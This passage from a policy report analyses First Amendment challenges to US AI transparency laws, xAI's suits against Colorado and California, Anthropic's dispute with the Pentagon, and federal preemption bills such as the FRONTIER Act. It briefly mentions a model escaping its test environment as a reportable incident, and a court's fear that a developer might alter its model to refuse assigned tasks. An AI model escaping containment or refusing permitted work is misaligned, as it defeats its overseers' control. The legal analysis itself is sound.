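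A law that requires a company to say something dictates content, so judges apply strict scrutiny unless there is a reason to use a lower standard. The usual reason is that the speech is commercial, which covers advertising and other statements closely connected with a sale. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that they might.

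For years courts treated most factual disclosures by businesses this way. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) traces how that changed. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made centres opposed to abortion post notices about services, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that many kinds of facts they must disclose are controversial. The Ninth Circuit upheld a required notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, but rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk.

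Two other Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 matter more for AI safety. The first concerned a law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and other controversial subjects. The judges held that these reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, though they suggested that a state could make a company disclose its existing policies. The second concerned a law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children and what they were doing to reduce them, which is similar to what an AI developer's safety plan would contain. The judges blocked this law too, because it would have made companies give opinions about harmful content.

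Sokhansanj and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, suspect that judges are drawing an unstated line. Judges seem comfortable with laws that make a company explain how its product works, but suspicious of laws that make it call the product harmful. If that is right, the way a legislature words such a law matters a good deal in court.

### Colorado replaces its law before a judge can rule

Colorado passed the broadest state law on AI in 2024. It required developers and business users to take "reasonable care" to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI sued in spring 2026, before the law took effect. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), the company mainly argued that the state was compelling speech by making it change Grok's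 training, standing instructions and answers. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that this was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI, and that xAI and the department argued that Colorado was imposing "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity.

The free-speech argument has some force for a general chatbot that people ask about race and sex, but much less for software that scores loan applications. Refusing someone a loan is conduct that civil-rights law already regulates, and a bank could hardly avoid that law by claiming its scoring formula expressed a point of view.

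No judge decided between these positions. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at both sides' joint request, according to HR Dive. The legislature then took less than two weeks to pass a replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) describes it as a narrower law on automated decisions. The new law relies mainly on notices and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge this law too.

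The law was already in trouble before the lawsuit. Legislators had postponed it once, in August 2025, and a working group set up by the governor published proposed changes on 17 March 2026. The suit probably determined the timing and weakened the people who wanted to keep the duty of care. Opponents of a state AI law may not need to win in court if the threat of losing persuades legislators to back down, a response that is close to the opposite of backlash.

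The new design is also easier to defend. Telling people that software helped decide their application is a clearly factual disclosure, so a court would probably review it under *Zauderer*. But applicants lose the general duty to prevent discrimination, which might have protected them even if they never read a notice.

### Training data and carbon emissions

California requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI, including the sources, the approximate size of the datasets, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued as the law took effect in January 2026, claiming that the law forced the company to speak and give away trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought the case worth watching despite the law's modest demands, because companies could reuse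 xAI's constitutional arguments against other AI laws.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law in March. He held that the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. xAI had argued that the law's real aim was to remove bias from training data, but its evidence came from a supporter's testimony, and Bernal found nothing about bias in the statute. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law*.

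Still, Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny where many judges would once have used *Zauderer*. He thought it too early to say whether the law required more than it needed to, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse him, and that the court had not ruled ten days later. *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) describes a brief supporting the state from the institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. The brief argued that large companies control what the public can find out about AI systems, so a transparency law gives citizens more to speak about.

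We may learn more about how the Ninth Circuit will treat AI laws from a decision on greenhouse gases. Business groups challenged two California climate disclosure laws, and a divided panel ruled on both on 9 November 2026 (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). The first law makes companies with more than $1 billion in revenue report their emissions. The panel held that reports on a company's own emissions, and on those from the energy it buys, are commercial speech because investors use them. It applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted studies showing that mandatory reports had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

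The same judges treated emissions from a company's suppliers and customers differently. They thought these figures describe other people's conduct and are only loosely connected to what investors need, so they applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail. The second law would have made companies publish a report on the financial risks climate change poses to them. The judges found it probably unconstitutional as a whole because it required subjective assessments of a contested question. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), both blocked requirements will stay on hold for the foreseeable future.

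The decision is preliminary, and the full court or the Supreme Court may rule differently. The trial judge must also decide whether the valid part of the emissions law can stand without the invalid part. If it can't, the whole law could be struck down.

### One safety duty, three wordings

Suppose a state law requires each large AI developer to publish a plan that assesses the risk of its models causing a catastrophe and explains why its safeguards are adequate. The developer must also report any safety incident to a state agency within 15 days.

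The first step is to separate speech from conduct. Testing a model, guarding it against theft and writing down a procedure are conduct, which a state can normally require if it has a rational reason. Publishing the plan and filing the report are speech, so requiring them needs closer scrutiny.

Under strict scrutiny, the state would have little trouble showing a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but more trouble showing that the law is narrowly tailored. The company would argue that the agency could read the plan in confidence, test the models itself or publish its own warnings. The state could reply that officials may be slow or timid and that outsiders need to check the plan too. That reply is reasonable, but courts applying strict scrutiny seldom accept one like it, so the duty to publish would probably fail. The duty to report incidents has a better chance because the agency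 often has no other way to learn that someone has broken into a company's systems, and a confidential report is already a milder requirement than publication.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to show that published AI safety plans make people safer in practice, as California did for emissions. These plans are too new to have that kind of record, so the state might have to rely on evidence from fields such as aviation, where accident reporting has a long history. An exception for trade secrets and security details would help show that the law goes no further than it must. *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025) is a useful precedent for the state. In that case, a Ninth Circuit panel treated Oregon's requirement that drug makers report on their prices as commercial speech and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

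The *Zauderer* standard applies only if the required statement is factual and uncontroversial. "Someone copied our model on 3 May" is a factual statement. An estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is a judgement on which experts disagree, so it resembles the disputed cancer warnings. A statement that safeguards are "adequate" is an opinion.

Courts would therefore treat three versions of the law quite differently. No court has ruled on such a law, so the entries below are forecasts based on these precedents.

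| Wording | Strict | Intermediate | *Zauderer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an assessment of the risk your models pose to society and explain why your safeguards are adequate | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Publish the safety procedures you follow, the tests you ran and the results | Probably fails | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Tell the agency within 15 days if someone steals a model or a model escapes its test environment | May survive | Survives | Survives |

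Wording also affects which column applies. A judge would probably see the first version as another opinion about risk, like the reports on children's safety, and choose strict scrutiny. The second looks more like a description of a product, especially if the law covers only models offered for sale and presents the information as something customers can use. The drafters should also define "incident" with a list of events. Otherwise the company has to judge what counts as unsafe, which is again a matter of opinion. A clause stating that each duty remains in force if a court strikes down another would avoid the problem that now threatens the emissions law.

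The safer wording lets a company that must publish only the procedures it follows get by with weak ones, and a company with no procedures has nothing to publish. The state can fix this by requiring the tests directly and limiting the required disclosure to a record of what happened. That works only if courts treat testing as conduct rather than speech. If judges accepted xAI's claim that developing a model is expression, a company could also challenge the duty to test. That argument, which xAI made against a discrimination law, could therefore damage safety law more than any ruling on disclosure.

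### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Governments can also punish a company for what it says, and the law on that is older and more settled. The main AI example began as a contract dispute. US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in essays and interviews.

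On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, the department would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use emergency powers to compel it. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on matters unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in California, and in March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* calls the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation."

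A company that claims retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech. In her final decision on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

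She had strong evidence of motive. In its written justification, the department complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." It had also claimed that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, but backed away when the facts showed otherwise. Days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security. Soon afterwards, the department was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close."

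Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's public criticism, and so its freedom to argue for safety limits, but did not give the company a right to impose those limits on a customer. She wrote that the department could choose any AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

The department had issued a second designation under a different statute, which only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review. That court had already declined to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the decision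 lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse national-security tasks.

The judges disagreed mostly about the word "manipulate". The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a system, steal data from it or otherwise manipulate it. The majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, so a company that openly enforces limits in a contract can qualify. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive and hostile acts. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, criticises the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that any supplier with restrictive licence terms could now be at risk.

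The majority also found no constitutional violation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, a developer can criticise the Pentagon freely but may still lose defence business for refusing to remove a safety limit, as long as the government acts because of the refusal and not the criticism.

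### Why these rulings can disable safety law

Copyright rulings leave a state free to require safety testing, but a free-speech ruling can suspend a safety law before anyone has to comply. If the Supreme Court held on free-speech grounds that one state may not require developers to publish safety plans, the other 49 states and Congress could not require it either. The Court's rulings also affect cases far from their original subject. Its decision about abortion notices now shapes cases about training data and cancer warnings, and Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a ruling against one badly drafted statute could set a precedent for striking down better ones.

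A ruling against compelled publication would leave testing requirements, security rules and liability for negligence largely intact, and a state could still ask for confidential reports. But it would weaken safety law considerably, because outside researchers, journalists and rival companies could no longer compare what a developer promised with what it did. The public would have to trust the agency receiving the reports to notice broken promises.

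Defenders of strong speech protection reply that a government with power over AI companies will use it for political ends. Their best evidence is Anthropic's case, which attracted allies from across the political spectrum. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) was joined by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the libertarian Cato Institute. President Trump had already ordered agencies in July 2025 to buy only models free of what the administration considers ideological bias. A regulator that can reject inadequate safety plans could reject every plan from companies that criticise the president by calling it inadequate. The Justice Department made a version of this argument against Colorado only weeks after Lin stopped the same administration from punishing Anthropic.

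The danger is real, but courts can guard against it without applying strict scrutiny to every disclosure requirement. Anthropic won in California because its essays and interviews are speech under any theory, and because the test for retaliation concerns the government's motive. That protection would survive even if courts ruled that chatbot output is not speech and that requirements to publish safety reports need only pass a lenient test. A state order that chatbots praise the governor would be a harder case, because the company might have said nothing itself. Protection would then have to rest on users' right to receive information, which is a reason to hope that courts settle that right before they decide how much protection developers get.

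## How these lawsuits feed into the fight over AI safety law

Most of the lawsuits so far are not about catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The American rules aimed at such harm are in a handful of state laws that no court has yet ruled on. The lawsuits affect those laws mostly through Congress, where many of the companies, creators and parents who are in court are also lobbying over federal bills that would replace the state rules.

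### What the state laws require

California's first attempt, a bill called SB 1047, would have made developers test their largest models, keep the ability to shut them down and answer in court for some catastrophic harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which mainly makes companies write down what they do about serious risks and publish it. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models.)

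The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares SB 53 with the laws that followed it. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, protects the model from theft and controls its own internal use of it. It must also publish a report with each new model. After a serious safety incident, it has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report problems, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

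New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a third version, SB 315, which adds outside audits.

Neither the California law nor the New York one lets officials stop a company from releasing a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law while the most demanding ones failed. OpenAI is content with the result, and its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks other states to copy California, New York and Illinois while Washington works on a national standard.

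The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord covers some of the same ground as the state laws, but companies that break it don't face fines like those California can seek.

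### Preemption as a bargain

A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require more. A ceiling stops states from going further, which lawyers call preemption. AI companies want a ceiling, and most AI safety advocacy groups want a floor.

Companies could accept federal safety duties in return for a single rulebook, and safety groups could give up some state powers in return for rules that apply across the country, including powers that no state has claimed. Court rulings matter because both sides compare any deal with what they would have without one. If judges uphold state safety laws, companies without a federal deal face more regulation each year, so they have a reason to accept stricter federal duties. If judges strike the laws down, companies already have much of what preemption would give them.

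For example, suppose an appeals court struck down SB 53's publication rules in 2027. A developer that had been willing to accept federal audits to escape SB 53 would have less reason to accept them, and would probably offer less. Safety groups would lose bargaining power over federal legislation, even though the ruling did not involve Congress.

### From the 2025 moratorium to the executive order

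Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws without giving anything in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years, and it contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected, partly because the moratorium threatened her state's ELVIS Act. She and Senator Ted Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exceptions protected only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition a company could have disputed in almost any case. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying it would let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

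Supporters tried again that autumn. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes how House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. President Trump backed the idea on social media. Opponents organised quickly, and in a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), the signatories told the leaders of both parties that they strongly opposed another sweeping moratorium. Congress passed the defence bill without a moratorium.

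Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. It could not cancel a state law, because only Congress or a court can do that. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that even with all three branches of government involved, preemption will need a compromise between the parties. Jung works for TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, so this conclusion does not stem from a preference for state regulation.

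The order also directed White House staff to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety. Eight months later, the Justice Department supported xAI against a Minnesota ban whose supporters had talked at length about fake nudes of children. This did not formally contradict the order, because the exception applied to the planned bill and not to lawsuits, but a parents' group could reasonably question how much protection the exception offered.

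Besides using the courts, the administration pressured state legislators directly. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists the administration's three methods as political pressure, preemption and executive orders. In Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (2026), privacy lawyer David Stauss said the White House had helped to kill bills in Republican-run Utah and Florida. MultiState also notes that most of the hundreds of AI laws that states have passed do not require anything of developers, so the "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" that Trump complained about restricts them much less than the number of laws suggests.

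### The House and Senate bills of 2026

In March 2026 Blackburn released a draft that would override at least some state AI laws while keeping some state consumer-protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The draft also contained her clause against unlicensed AI training. Blackburn had helped to defeat preemption, but she was now offering it in exchange for concessions that included protection for creators.

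The first serious attempt at a deal over catastrophic risk came in June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. In their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that the rules had to survive changes of Congress and administration, and that only a law written by both parties could.

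The draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and pay licensed private auditors to check whether their precautions were adequate. According to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft makes no distinction between federalising a law and preempting it. State attorneys general would have shared enforcement of the federal version.

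OpenAI had published a similar idea two days before the draft came out. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent state safety laws into federal law.

Safety groups disliked the exchange. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The Institute for Law & AI published a more favourable assessment, which called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

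In July Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which moved some way in that direction. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its duties, which increase with the size of the company:

- Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a report when it releases one and must tell the government about critical safety incidents.
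- A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate. "Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

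If those independent assessors conclude that a catastrophe may be imminent, they have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. The company can demand a hearing and go to court, but ignoring an order could cost it $10 million a day.

Neither California nor New York has a power like this. In exchange, states would lose the right to impose new duties on developers related to publishing information about catastrophic risk, independent auditing or incident reporting.

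Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were discussing a separate proposal, which included a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could introduce a bill before the election.

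| Proposal | What states would lose | What they would keep | Federal safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | Laws that make AI easier to adopt; general laws | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing models, for three years | Laws on how people use AI; copyright; injury claims | Published frameworks, audits, incident reports |
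| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Laws on use; general laws; laws protecting minors | The same, plus emergency power to suspend a model |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Not settled | Duty of care; power to block a model |

Successive House proposals expanded companies' safety duties and exempted them from less state law. On paper, the FRONTIER Act is a fairly good trade for people worried about catastrophe, but it would give the emergency power to a commerce secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss. State attorneys general could fine a company that failed to publish its plans, but they could not suspend a model if the secretary chose not to act. One purpose of state law is to protect against a passive administration, and the bill would limit that protection.

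### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote the morning after the election that the result would determine much of AI policy, even though AI was not the deciding issue for most voters. He expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with narrower preemption and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models.

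Passing a bill would be harder than the size of the Democrats' victory suggests. Hashim used early projections of up to 56 Democratic senators and 261 House members. On those figures, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, which is plausible. But Trump can still veto a bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members.

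The bargaining would therefore be over Trump's signature, and the obvious concession is preemption, which he has repeatedly requested. Hashim thinks he might sign a tough bill anyway, because the defeat may push him to change advisers and because companies will not want to antagonise a Democratic Congress. That is possible but hard to forecast. If Hashim is right, safety groups would get more from the 2027 law, with fewer concessions from states. If he is wrong, Congress may pass nothing, because Democrats who expect to win the presidency in 2028 have a reason to wait for better terms.

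Democrats also disagree among themselves. Bracy reports that progressives such as Senator Bernie Sanders want to curb the development of superintelligence and pause data centre construction, while Representative Scott Peters, who backs the FRONTIER Act, finds the debate "pretty devoid of fact". Manny Rutinel, a main author of the Colorado AI law that the state replaced after xAI sued, will join the House after defeating a Republican who sat on the House committee responsible for much of AI policy.

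Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, and any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

### Who gets an exception

Sponsors of a preemption bill can most easily win over an organised opponent by exempting the laws it cares about. That group then has less reason to defend other laws. Creators and parents might therefore stop defending state safety laws once a bill protected copyright and children.

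Blackburn's brief deal in 2025 is the best-documented case of an exception bringing someone into a coalition. She withdrew when the exception looked weak, then returned to the opposition and led it, so the moratorium's supporters lost far more than one vote. State safety law benefited, although she had raised a different issue.

Children's safety followed a similar course in 2026. The June draft promised to preserve laws on the use of AI, laws of general application and claims for injury, and it named child sexual abuse material. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complained that the draft traded away child-safety law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The critics had found a real ambiguity, although Trahan's list of exceptions appears to contradict their complaint. Future of Privacy Forum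 explains that a law on how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive, while one that required changes to the model's training might count as regulating development. If a state prohibited chatbots from ever encouraging a child to self-harm, a developer could reply that only retraining would achieve this, and that Congress had barred states from regulating training.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced less than seven weeks after the draft, explicitly exempts laws protecting minors. In a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Peters credited researchers, experts and "civil society advocates" with improving the bill. This is good evidence that objections changed the text, although he did not name the groups or the clause.

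Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed preemption after the revision and complained that the bill had no route for whistleblowers to report violations. Between June and July, children's advocates had gained an exception and whistleblowers had lost the protection included in the June draft, which is roughly what one would expect if well-organised groups do best. Laws like SB 53 are vulnerable in this kind of bargaining because their benefits are spread thinly across the public.

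There is no clear evidence yet that any group has stopped defending state safety laws because it won an exception. That prediction is reasonable, but the groups have mostly fought on the same side since 2025.

### Whether lawsuits drive companies to Congress

Many people predict that companies facing dozens of suits will ask Congress for a single federal rule, and that the rule will also override state safety laws. The reasoning is sound, and Section 230 came about in much this way after the Prodigy judgment, but the evidence from AI is weaker.

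OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in March 2025, before most of the lawsuits were filed. The request came two months before the first major ruling in *Garcia* and three months before the first rulings on training generative AI. OpenAI objected to the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced, not to lawsuits. Trump's demand for one federal standard also concerned state regulation.

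The House bills would also do little to protect a company from lawsuits by families or authors. Trahan's office states that the June draft would preserve product-liability claims and copyright, and the FRONTIER Act preserves laws of general application. OpenAI could comply fully and still face the eight attorneys general who sued it in October. The bill would even let those officials receive companies' safety reports and help enforce the federal rules.

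A closer fit is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from many civil suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using AI, if the developers publish certain documents about how their models work. But Lummis was anticipating suits, like the California and Utah legislators who wrote liability rules before any court had ruled. The bill has not passed.

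Litigation is most clearly connected to preemption when companies sue to block state laws while their allies seek a federal override. xAI has sued Colorado, Minnesota and California, and the Justice Department has backed it in the Colorado and Minnesota cases. A victory in any of the three would remove a state law that supporters of preemption might otherwise have to negotiate to override. Any company that wants fewer state rules and can afford lawyers can bring such a suit, even if it isn't losing in court.

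If juries began to award billions to families, developers would value a liability shield far more than relief from SB 53, and they might accept strict safety duties to get one. Safety groups would then face an awkward choice between regulation before a disaster and compensation afterwards.

### Whether the lawsuits crowd out catastrophic risk

Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe fear that lawsuits over songs, books and chatbots will draw public attention away from that risk. Their critics have long feared that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now.

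Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' fear in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present effects on society, and others read about its benefits. They all then rated how much various risks worried them.

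People were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, so one fear does not seem to push out another.

For lawsuits, though, the important question is the reverse one of whether a story about a teenager and a chatbot makes people care less about catastrophic risk. The main finding makes this less likely, but the experiments did not test it directly. They also measured concern just after people read a few headlines, so the results are weak evidence of how concern would change after a year of trials.

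Congress has limited time for AI, even if people's capacity to worry about it may grow. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and the Senate votes on few bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have worked on both the harms raised in these lawsuits and catastrophic risk. In September 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing at which Megan Garcia, the mother in the *Garcia* case, described her son's death. Less than two weeks later he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers of the most advanced models submit them to federal testing for catastrophic risks. In October they introduced the GUARD Act, which would keep AI companions away from children. The two had already responded to the training rulings with a bill for authors.

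For them, at least, the issues reinforced each other. They seem to treat copyright, child safety and catastrophic risk as parts of one complaint about companies that do as they please. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. Neither the testing bill nor the GUARD Act had become law by then.

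Social media is a more discouraging precedent. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, argued after the midterms that Congress's failure to regulate the platforms after 2016 left the job to judges and juries. The lawsuits kept the subject in the news for years without producing a law. They may even have made inaction easier, since politicians can say the courts are dealing with it.

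Catastrophic risk can also draw lawmakers' attention without a lawsuit. Trahan has said that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, moved her to back the June draft, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### Where a ruling has changed a bill

Lawsuits have visibly shaped state law and some federal bills on particular harms, and in two cases the suit mattered more than any decision in it. Colorado's legislature replaced its AI law within weeks of xAI's suit, although no judge had ruled on the merits. The GUARD Act, a federal bill, followed testimony from a plaintiff.

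The link between these lawsuits and federal bills on catastrophic risk is mostly speculation. In March 2026, Judge Bernal refused to suspend California's training-data law, and a June draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have preempted it. Trahan's office says this was because the law applies to tiny developers and open-source projects as well as giants, though the timing could also suggest that the industry turned to Congress after losing in court. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause would apparently leave the California law in place, so if xAI or its allies did ask Congress for help, they soon lost it.

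Trahan's explanation of the June draft comes closer to linking the lawsuits to AI safety law. Her office says that the preemption would end after three years so that Congress has to revisit matters including "relevant case law". The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no expiry date.

The omission could matter a good deal, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. Suppose the FRONTIER Act passed, and a company then persuaded the courts that making it publish a safety framework was unconstitutional compelled speech. Judges usually try to save the rest of a law when they strike down one part. If they kept the preemption clause, the federal requirement would be gone, and states would still be unable to impose new transparency duties on developers, even a more careful version that the courts might have accepted, until Congress acted again.

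Drafters could prevent this by adding one sentence that ends preemption of a state duty if a court strikes down its federal counterpart. They could also rely more on the Senate's duty of care, which is less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a duty to publish because it regulates what a company does.

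## Which institutions produce settlements that last

The AI bills that Congress may take up in 2027 are bargains, and neither side gains much from a bargain that the next Congress or court undoes. A durable settlement has to survive changes of government, and the losing side has to stop trying to overturn it. Many rules meet only one of these conditions.

### What makes a rule last

Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, argue that enacting a law only begins the struggle over it. A law lasts if it changes the politics around it, by giving people money, organisations or habits that they will defend. Political scientists call this effect policy feedback.

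In 1978 Congress let airlines set their own fares and routes, and set a date for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected them from competition. New airlines entered the market, and older ones spent heavily on rebuilding their networks around hub airports. Within a few years restoring regulation would have been expensive, and the agency that might have led that effort no longer existed. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it did not change how Congress wrote tax bills. Lobbyists returned to the same committees and recovered much of what they had lost.

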